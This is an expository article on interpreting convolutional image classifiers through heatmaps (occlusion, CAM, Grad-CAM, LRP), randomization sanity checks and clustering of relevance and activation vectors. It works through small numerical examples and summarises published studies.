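# Interpreting convolutional networks from their outputs and activation clusters

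## Convolutional networks and what can be recorded from them

A convolutional neural network is a type of neural network, used mainly for images, that computes its output by sliding small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across its input. Designers choose the network's layout. During training, an optimization procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. Nobody decides what any one filter is for, and training does not produce an explanation of how the finished network distinguishes, for example, woodpeckers from sparrows.

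Researchers who want such an account can read the weights and try to work out what they compute, or they can run the network on images and record the final scores and the intermediate numbers in each layer. Most work on image classifiers relies on such records, taken from near the end of the network. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that research concentrates on the final classifier and the features that feed it, while the study of earlier layers is at an early stage and mostly covers those close to the output.

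Convolutional networks are now used alongside vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch draw information from every other. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists a convolutional network at 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 image categories, and its new transformer, which is similar in size and amount of computation, at 84.2%. The largest vision models are transformers, but in *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) also trained small convolutional networks to imitate their seven-billion-parameter transformer, for use on devices with little computing power.

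### From image to logit

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three values for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer might cover 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, which makes 27 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant (the bias). A function called ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is an activation, which is large where the patch matches the filter's pattern of positive and negative weights and zero where the match is poor. The network repeats these steps at each position in the image, using the same weights.

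A unit, or channel, is one learned filter. A layer has many units, which together produce a feature map, a grid with one activation per unit at each position. (Some authors use "feature map" for the grid of a single channel.) An activation vector is the list of all channel values at one position, or the list of channel averages over the whole image.

The next layer treats this feature map as its input. Its filters span all the channels below, so the activation of unit $d$ at position $r$ is

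$$a_d(r) = \max\Big(0,\; b_d + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_{d,c}(\delta)\, a'_c(r+\delta)\Big),$$

where $a'_c$ is channel $c$ of the layer below, $\delta$ runs over the small window that the filter covers, and $b_d$ is the bias. Each layer sees a little further than the one before, because a 3 by 3 window on a feature map takes in values that themselves came from 3 by 3 windows. Most networks also shrink the grid as they go, so that late layers have few positions and many channels.

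Designers group layers into blocks. ResNet-34, a common network from 2015, has some initial layers and then four blocks. Given a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, its last block produces a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels, or 49 activation vectors of length 512. What happens after that is much simpler than what happened before. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, write the whole classifier as a chain:

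$$x \xrightarrow{\text{encoder}} h \xrightarrow{\text{average pooling}} z \xrightarrow{\text{linear classifier}} y$$

Here $x$ is the image and the encoder is the full stack of convolutional blocks. The encoder's output $h$ holds one activation vector $h_r$ for each of $R$ positions. Average pooling takes the mean of these vectors, $z = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r h_r$. The linear classifier has one weight vector $c_j$ for each class $j$, and computes the class's raw score, or logit, as the dot product $y_j = z \cdot c_j$ (leaving out the bias). A last step turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, $x$ has 150,528 numbers, $h$ has 25,088, $z$ has 512 and $y$ has 1,000.

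Pooling discards position, so shuffling the 49 vectors of $h$ changes neither $z$ nor any logit. If the arrangement of parts in an image affects the logits, the encoder must already represent that arrangement in the activation vectors themselves.

### Four positions and two channels

This example illustrates the last two steps and is small enough to check by hand. Let $h$ have four positions and two channels, and let one class have the weights $(1, -1)$.

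| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The network averages first, which gives $z = (2, 1.5)$, and then applies the weights: $2 \cdot 1 + 1.5 \cdot (-1) = 0.5$. Scoring each position first and averaging the four scores gives 0.5 as well. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that the order never matters for a network with this layout, since

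$$\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_r h_r\Big)\cdot c_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \big(h_r \cdot c_j\big).$$

The right-hand side splits the logit into one contribution per position, which is the basis of the heatmaps called class activation maps. The split is exact only when a single linear layer follows the pooling. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG end in several layers with ReLUs between them, so the split fails for them.

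Suppose that, over thousands of images, channel 1 is high on patches that show a wheel and channel 2 is high on patches that show grass. A researcher might describe positions 1 and 2 as showing the concept "wheel". In this literature, a concept is a recurring visual pattern that a method links to a unit, to a direction (a weighted mix of channels) or to a cluster of activation vectors. Boubekki and Clemmensen allow these patterns to be more or less meaningful, and give "a blue sky" as one of the clearer cases. The name always comes from outside the network, because nothing in the vector $(4, 0)$ refers to wheels. Someone has to look at the patches and choose the word.

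### Outputs, activations, weights and interventions

**Outputs alone** show what the network does. A researcher can feed it images, record the logits and see which changes to the images change the answer. This is enough to measure accuracy or to find that a classifier fails on photographs taken at night, but it reveals little about how the network gets from image to answer. The logit of 0.5 in the toy case would also result if all four positions held the vector $(0.5, 0)$, so the output does not distinguish an image with strong evidence on both sides from one with hardly any evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistical standards, treats this as a limit in principle, because many distinct explanations fit the same pairs of input and output.

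**Recorded activations** do separate those two images. They show what information a layer holds, at which positions, and which image features accompany it, but not whether later layers use it. If the class weights in the toy case change from $(1, -1)$ to $(0, -1)$, every activation stays the same and channel 1 is still high on wheels, but it no longer contributes to this class's logit. Recording from $h$ cannot reveal this change. Naming a unit after the images that excite it most, a common practice, has the same limitation, which is why Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) classify it as a correlational explanation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

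**Weights** show what function of its inputs a unit computes and which later units receive the result. The weight of −1 means that channel 2 lowers this logit for every possible image. Anyone who has all the weights can calculate the network's response to any input, but ResNet-34 has more than 20 million, too many for a person to understand the network by reading them. A single weight is also hard to interpret on its own, because it links two units and can be related to wheels or grass only by someone who already knows what both units respond to.

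**Interventions** show what depends on what by changing a number inside the network during a run and computing the remaining layers from the changed value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. Setting a unit in $H_2$ to zero overrides part of one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The network has no internal randomness, so a given image and a given change always produce the same result. In the toy case, setting channel 2 to zero everywhere raises the logit from 0.5 to 2, and setting channel 1 to zero lowers it to −1.5. The main problem is redundancy, because setting a unit that matters to zero can leave the output unchanged if another pathway compensates.

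*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) arranges such evidence on Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. If a property can be predicted from a layer's activations, the researcher may say that the layer contains information about it, but not that the layer computes it. If intervening on a component changes the output, the researcher may claim that effect under the conditions tested, but not that the component is the sole cause or that the effect will hold on other inputs. Joshi and colleagues write about language models, but their argument does not depend on the type of network, and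 Wan and colleagues sort image-recognition methods by the same three rungs.

### Mechanisms and circuits

A mechanism is a causal account of the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the version from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions, and the organization through which they produce the phenomenon. "Channel 2 lowers the logit" describes part of a mechanism. A fuller account would also explain how the encoder computes channel 2 from pixels.

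In practice, researchers use the word "mechanistic" loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes a narrow technical sense, which requires causal claims about the network's intermediate representations, from a broad sense that covers any study of a model's internals. Clustering activation vectors is mechanistic only in the broad sense. Testing inputs against outputs doesn't meet the narrow definition either. The narrow sense is the useful one here because it leaves open whether a record of activations shows how the network computes.

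The term "mechanistic interpretability" began with work on convolutional networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps, heatmaps of important pixels that were meeting growing scepticism. His group interpreted networks by examining their weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this approach in *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from Google. They proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

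Their main example is a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. An earlier layer contains cruder curve units. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects a crude unit to a full unit of the same orientation. When the researchers plotted this grid, the strong positive weights lay along an arc, with small or negative weights around them. The full unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Crude units of the opposite orientation suppress it through negative weights. A later unit for cars works similarly, with positive weights for car windows at the top of its input area and for wheels at the bottom.

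An account like this is attractive mainly because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what an edit to the weights will do, or even write the weights from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network for curves by hand, following a recipe they had read from InceptionV1. Records of activations alone would not have supplied that recipe. The artificial network's units roughly matched the originals on synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations.

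Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual units, mostly in one network. Their account of curve detectors leaves out many smaller weights whose role they do not know, and their plots merge two successive layers and ignore the ReLU between them. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated patterns, are a worse obstacle. If two connected units each respond to five patterns, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections at once.

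Interpreting weights also requires recorded activations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve units detect curves, and only three of them concern weights. The other four rest on how the units respond to images optimized to excite them, photographs, drawn curves, and photographs rotated step by step. The researchers needed those responses to identify the units as curve units before they could interpret the arc of positive weights.

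## Heatmaps computed from the output, and clusters of heatmaps

Identifying units one at a time, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, takes too long for someone who only wants to know why a classifier labelled one photograph "horse". People with that question usually use heatmaps, also called saliency maps. A heatmap is a colour overlay that shows how much each pixel or region of an image contributed to an output, such as the logit for "horse". The score for each pixel or region is called its attribution.

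### Covering part of the image

The simplest way to compute a heatmap is occlusion. The researcher covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records the change in the logit, then moves the cover along and repeats. A patch gets a high score if covering it makes the logit fall a lot.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to find out whether an ImageNet classifier located objects or relied on their surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the prediction changed to "tennis ball". They recorded the probability of the correct class, which depends on the logits of all the classes. The probability can drop because the evidence for the dog has shrunk or because the evidence for the ball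 has grown, and recording the "pomeranian" logit separates these cases.

They also tracked the channel in the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to each picture. In a photograph of a car, that channel responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. So the strongest activation in a layer isn't necessarily the one that matters most to the output.

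The example from the previous section, with four positions and a logit of 0.5, shows what occlusion measures in an ideal case. In this case, covering a position sets its activation vector to (0, 0) and leaves the other three vectors unchanged. Covering position 1, whose dot product with the class weights is 4, lowers the logit from 0.5 to −0.5, while covering position 3, whose dot product is −2, raises it from 0.5 to 1.

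A real cover, such as a grey square, has edges of its own, which change the activation vectors at neighbouring positions. The covered image is also unlike anything in the training set, which may explain part of the drop. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, reduced this problem by replacing patches with a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. Blurring does not help when parts of the image are redundant. If either of two wheels is enough for the network to recognize a car, covering one of them changes little, so both get low scores. Occlusion is also slow, since a fine map takes hundreds of runs per image.

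### A class score for each position

Class activation mapping needs only one run. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for networks that end in average pooling and a single linear layer. Such a network can average and apply the class weights in either order, so each position has its own class score, $h_r \cdot c_j$, and the logit is the average of these scores. In the four-position example, the scores are 4, 2, −2 and −2. The class activation map is the grid of scores enlarged to the size of the image. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" was high on the round upper part and the map for "palace" was high on the flat lower part.

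Unlike AlexNet and VGG, GoogLeNet already ends with average pooling and a linear classifier, but its last feature map has only 7 by 7 positions, so its heatmaps are coarse. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers from all three networks, which left GoogLeNet with a 14 by 14 grid. They then added one convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear classifier to each network and trained it further. These changes reduced accuracy somewhat. The share of ImageNet validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.

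The maps were tested by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20% of each map's maximum. An answer counted as correct if at least one of five guesses had both the right class and the right box. The modified GoogLeNet, trained without boxes, had an error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet and 26.7% for GoogLeNet when trained with boxes.

These results show that the maps tend to fall on the right object. They are weaker evidence that the maps show what the classifier relied on, because a box test penalizes a map that correctly shows the classifier relying on the background. The grid can also mislead, because late activation vectors depend on a region much larger than their own cell, so a high score in one cell may come from pixels some distance away.

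Another problem is that two networks with identical predictions can have very different class activation maps. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all logits by the same amount, which changes the maps but leaves every probability unchanged. In the example, adding (0, 2) to every class turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 1), and the position scores become 4, 4, 2 and 4. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the ambiguity because the added vector cancels, but the result then explains a preference between two classes rather than a single logit.

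Boubekki and Clemmensen use a variant that divides each score by the squared length of the class's weight vector $c_j$. A position whose activation vector equals $c_j$ then scores 1, which makes maps easier to compare across classes. For finer detail, they group positions in earlier layers that have similar activations and give each group the average of the scores it covers.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended class activation mapping to networks with any layers after the feature map. These networks have no single weight from a channel to a class, so Grad-CAM uses gradients in its place. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes slightly. For each channel $k$, Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all positions, uses the average $\alpha_k$ as the channel's weight, and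 sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial h_{r,k}}, \qquad L_j(r) = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k h_{r,k}\Big).$$

In the four-position example, raising channel 1 by one unit at a single position raises the average by a quarter, so the weights are ¼ and −¼. The map is 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Apart from the factor of a quarter, this is the class activation map without its negative scores. Selvaraju and colleagues removed them because those positions probably belong to other classes, and found that maps that kept them located objects less well. But the reader can no longer see that half the image counted against the class.

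Grad-CAM worked on VGG-16 without retraining, so the network kept its original classification accuracy. Its localization error with one guess allowed was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for class activation maps on the modified VGG. The maps looked much like occlusion maps and took far less computation to produce.

When more layers follow, the averaged gradient is only an approximation. It holds for small changes around the given image, and it combines effects from different positions. If increasing channel 1 at the top of the image raises the logit and increasing it at the bottom lowers the logit equally, the channel's average gradient is zero and it contributes nothing to the map.

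Grad-CAM maps are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them by the output of Guided Backpropagation and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel, but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. It shows outlines and fur sharply, but they noticed that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical.

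### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In a linear model, input $i$ contributes its value times its weight, and the contributions add up to the output (apart from the bias). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, extended this idea to nonlinear classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit as the total relevance and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ below it in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

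$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by values near zero.

In the example, the channel averages are 2 and 1.5 and the weights are 1 and −1, so channel 1 receives a relevance of 2 and channel 2 receives −1.5. Channel 1's activations are 4, 3, 0 and 1, and dividing its relevance in proportion to them gives 1, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Channel 2's activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75. The totals for the four positions are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. They add up to the logit of 0.5, and each equals the class activation score at its position divided by four.

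LRP can continue from there through the encoder to the pixels, so its maps are much finer, but it requires choosing among rules. A common one, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. It gives cleaner pictures but has a serious flaw.

### Randomization tests

A heatmap that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog can look convincing without explaining the network, because a program that only traces outlines would highlight the dog too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can explain a trained network only if it changes when what the network learned is removed.

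They removed that content in two ways. In the model test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or in a cascade from the output down to the first layer. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels. They then compared the new heatmaps with the originals, using rank correlations and measures of visual similarity. The networks were an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

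| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed clearly in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | Changed clearly in both tests |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Kept the outline of the object, but positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals |
| Guided Backpropagation | Stayed almost the same under random weights and still covered the digit under shuffled labels |
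| Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed almost the same under random weights |

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, produces maps that can easily mislead a viewer. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, a bird was still visible in the maps. But the rank correlation with the original map, computed on signed values, had dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Methods of this kind multiply the gradient by the image or something close to it, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is.

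Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem affected more methods. They tested eight families of methods that alter the backward pass, and all except DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that were nearly independent of the later layers. For example, LRP with the $z^+$ rule, applied to VGG-16, produced practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph.

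They also explained why. Under the $z^+$ rule, each backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost every starting vector toward the same direction. For example, if each layer passes 60% of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to its neighbour, relevance that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and (0.504, 0.496) after three. Relevance that starts as (0, 1) becomes (0.496, 0.504) after three. After a few more layers, the two results are too similar to tell which class the map was supposed to explain. The basic LRP rule given above avoids this because negative contributions keep the vectors from converging. In ReLU networks without biases, that rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so its maps are noisier.

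Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even after the randomization reached the early layers. Correcting the bug weakens the original result but does not overturn it, because in their own runs Guided Backpropagation still gave the same map when only the last layer was randomized.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the test itself. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and a random network may both give maps of the digit, and both maps may be right. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from the outline of everything in view. In one, each image paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided Backpropagation passed because it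 highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. This shows that its maps depend on training, but not that they depend on the last layers, because the two networks differed in every layer.

Binder and colleagues, who include several developers of LRP, argued that the test favours noisy maps. One of the usual similarity measures contains the covariance between two maps, so a method that outputs random dots scores close to the best possible value. Randomizing from the top also preserves much of the network's behaviour, because channels with large activations below the random layers will probably still contribute most to the output. Their theorem compares two groups with the same number of activations, one at least five times stronger than the other, and gives a chance of about 6% that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one.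 In ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carry so much of the signal that the logits remain correlated with their original values after that layer is randomized. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

They supported this with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. Predictions fell more when they blurred the regions that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants marked as important than when they blurred those chosen by the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They advise using randomization as a pass-or-fail test and not for ranking the methods that pass.

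That advice seems right, but it is not a defense of the $z^+$ rule. Sixt and colleagues compared the maps for two classes by changing only the logit being explained, not the network, so arguments about what survives randomization do not apply to their result. A map from such a method can still mark regions to which the network responds strongly, which may be why it does well under occlusion, but it is poor evidence about why the network chose one class over another.

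### From one heatmap to many

Even a reliable heatmap covers one image, and nobody can look through thousands of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to sort them in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four main steps:

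1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small common size, which makes them comparable and removes fine detail.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and split the resulting network of links into groups with few links between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each nearly separate group produces one eigenvalue close to zero, so a jump after the fourth eigenvalue suggests four groups.

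A person then looks at a few images from each group and tries to work out what they have in common.

The heatmaps for the class "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs, fell into four groups. In one group, the relevance was on horses and riders, and in another it was on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it was on a source tag, a line of text near the bottom left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed the network's reliance on the tag because the tag also appeared in the test photographs.

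The researchers then removed the tag from some horse pictures, and the classifier no longer recognized them as horses. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier predicted "horse". These edits are good evidence that the tag affected the prediction, which the cluster alone only suggested. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarizes hand-made image descriptors, so the case demonstrates the clustering method and not a fault of convolutional networks.

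A cluster of heatmaps shows where the evidence lies and which images share that location. Here, this led someone to look at the relevant corner of the relevant images. The clusters did not show what the classifier detected in that corner. It might have responded to particular letters, any small text, or a thin bright line, all of which would give the same heatmaps. The clusters also did not show how the classifier computed this response or combined it with other evidence.

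Grouping heatmaps by location also causes problems. The tag formed clear clusters because it was always in nearly the same place, but differences in the photographs' shape still split its heatmaps into two groups. A logo whose position varied between images would produce heatmaps with little overlap, so the method could easily miss it.

### Clustering relevance by channel

One remedy is to cluster predictions by the relevance of each channel and ignore position. LRP assigns relevance to every hidden unit as it works back to the pixels, but most earlier work had not used these intermediate values, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). For each channel in one layer, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) sum the relevances over all positions. The sums form a relevance vector $\nu$ for the prediction, and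 a logo produces much the same vector wherever it appears in the image.

PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of the training images. This model describes the data as a sum of $K$ bell-shaped clouds,

$$p(\nu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its width and shape. (The simpler k-means method uses only centres.) The centres are the prototypes. For a new image, PCX finds the nearest prototype and compares the relevance of each channel. A prediction that lies far from every prototype counts as an outlier.

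In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to drone images of a flood. They used PIDNet, which marks the flooded pixels in an image, and a version of YOLO, which draws boxes around cars. Earlier work had used PCX only for image classification.

PIDNet required a new LRP rule because it contains gates, in which one branch produces a signal and another produces a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the signal's relevance already reflects the gate's effect. This keeps the total relevance correct, but the explanation omits the features that opened or closed the gate, even where they decided the outcome.

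For car detection they fitted four clusters, whose prototypes corresponded to white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry vehicles that made up 11% of the training samples. For floods they fitted ten, including long narrow floods, wide flooded plains and small floods in streets. They describe the car clusters as four strategies that the model developed, but they chose the number four themselves. The layer they used for cars is also in the first stage of the network, where units respond largely to colours and simple edges, which may be why the clusters differ mainly in colour. A later layer might group the same cars differently.

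In Heydari and colleagues' most interesting result, the network mistook a window in a roof for a white car. The most relevant channel was one whose top training examples showed the side windows of white vehicles. Its relevance was unusually high compared with the nearest prototype, so PCX labelled the prediction an outlier. This diagnosis is more specific than a heatmap, which would only have marked the roof window. But this is one selected example. They do not report how many of the network's errors PCX flags, or how many correct detections it flags by mistake, and a rescue team would need both figures before relying on the warning.

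### Strategic cluster graphs

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) criticize ordinary heatmaps for showing where in an image a network looks but not what it sees there. Their strategic cluster graphs group images by the concepts that mattered to each prediction.

Fel and colleagues use matrix factorization to approximate each image's activation vector, taken just before the final linear layer, as a sum of a few concept vectors $v_i$ with weights $u_i$. Because only a linear layer follows, each concept adds $u_i\,(v_i \cdot c_j)$ to the logit of class $j$, up to the approximation error, where $c_j$ is the layer's weight vector for that class. Several attribution methods therefore rank the concepts in the same order of importance. Fel and colleagues prove that this order is the best possible for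 their deletion test, in which they remove concepts starting with the most important and measure how the output falls.

Each image has a list of importance scores, one per concept. A projection method called UMAP places images with similar lists near each other on a two-dimensional plot, and the colour of each point shows the image's most important concept. Two photographs that look different can lie close together if the same concepts mattered for both. Fel and colleagues summarize each concept by its prevalence, which is how often it ranks first among the images of the class, and its reliability, which is the network's accuracy on the images where the concept ranks first.

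For a ResNet-50 and the class "lemon", peel texture ranked first in 90% of the images. The other concepts were the shape of a lemon wedge, green objects hanging on a tree, and piles of round yellow objects. When the piles ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time. The plots also helped explain false positives. When the network classified an orange as a lemon, the main concept was peel texture, and when it classified a cathedral roof as a lemon, the main concept was the wedge shape.

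Reliability is a correlation, so the 40% figure does not mean that the pile concept causes mistakes. Photographs of piles may be harder to classify, for instance because each fruit is small or other fruit lies among the lemons. Prevalence counts only the top concept in each image, so a concept that came a close second in every image would have a prevalence of zero. People named the concepts after looking at the image crops with the most of each one. "Peel texture" fits the mistaken orange well, but so would "dimpled and brightly coloured", and the plot would look the same under either name.

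## Clustering activation vectors with k-means

Clustering a layer's activation vectors groups positions or whole images that the layer represents similarly, even if no class score depends on the similarity. Unlike heatmaps, relevance vectors and importance scores, it doesn't require a researcher to choose an output to explain. The usual algorithm is k-means, which is fast and simple enough to run by hand.

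### The algorithm on four positions

K-means divides a set of vectors into $K$ clusters, a number that the researcher sets in advance. The centre $\mu_k$ of a cluster is the mean of its members, and the algorithm tries to minimize the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{r \in S_k} \lVert h_r - \mu_k \rVert^2,$$

where $S_k$ is the set of positions in cluster $k$. It begins with $K$ provisional centres, for example $K$ vectors picked at random from the data, and then alternates between two steps. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, and it moves every centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. Neither step can increase $J$, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change.

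The four positions in the running example have the activation vectors (4, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). Suppose $K$ is 2 and the algorithm starts with positions 1 and 2 as centres. Positions 3 and 4 are both nearer to position 2, so the first clusters are {1} and {2, 3, 4}, with centres (4, 0) and (1.33, 2) and a total $J$ of 6.67. Position 2 is now nearer to (4, 0) than to the mean of its own cluster, so the clusters become {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with centres (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). $J$ falls to 2, and nothing changes after that.

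With the class weights (1, −1), the two centres have class scores of 3 and −2. Each cluster holds half of the positions, so the average score is 0.5, which is the logit. This always works when the centres are means of the image's own vectors, because the class score is linear:

$$y_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{R}\,(\mu_k \cdot c_j),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of positions in cluster $k$. When the centres come from many images, the formula is only approximate. The clustering does lose detail, since positions 1 and 2 had scores of 4 and 2 and now both count as 3.

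K-means did not use the class weights to form the clusters. With weights of (0, −1), the same two clusters would have scores of −0.5 and −2.5.

### Choices that change the clusters

A researcher can cluster the vectors from all positions or average them into one vector per image and cluster the averages. In the example, the average is (2, 1.5), halfway between the two centres and unlike any of the four positions. Clustering positions can therefore separate the parts of a scene, while clustering averages groups images with similar average activations. K-means puts each vector in exactly one cluster, whereas matrix factorization can describe a vector as a mixture of concepts.

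The clusters also depend on the layer. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, found that clusters from early layers follow the edges in an image, while clusters from late layers are coarser and closer to the information that reaches the classifier. Combining layers may make clusters match object categories better. In *GCPV*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) studied object detectors. For each labelled object, they computed the channel weights that best reproduced the object's outline from a layer's activations, and then clustered these lists of weights with a hierarchical method instead of k-means. In the detector YOLOv5, 87% of the lists belonged to the most common category in their cluster when they used one layer, and 90% when they used three.

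That is a small gain, and a purer cluster isn't necessarily more meaningful. When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered only cars, they got groups for near, medium and distant cars, which would have misled someone expecting types of car.

K-means normally uses squared Euclidean distance, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. For example, a faint wheel might have the activation vector (0.5, 0). This vector points in almost the same direction as the wheel centre (3.5, 0.5), but its squared distance to that centre is 9.25, compared with 6.25 to the grass centre (0.5, 2.5), so k-means would group it with the grass. Scaling every vector to length 1 beforehand would group it with the wheels, but would discard the difference between a faint wheel and a strong one, which the class score depends on.

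Researchers also disagree about scaling the channels. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, divide each channel by its largest absolute activation so that channels with a wide range do not dominate the distances. Mikriukov and colleagues advise against normalizing their vectors because this can distort comparisons of filter strength. The network does not determine which choice is right, and rescaling channels can change the clusters even when the network's outputs stay the same.

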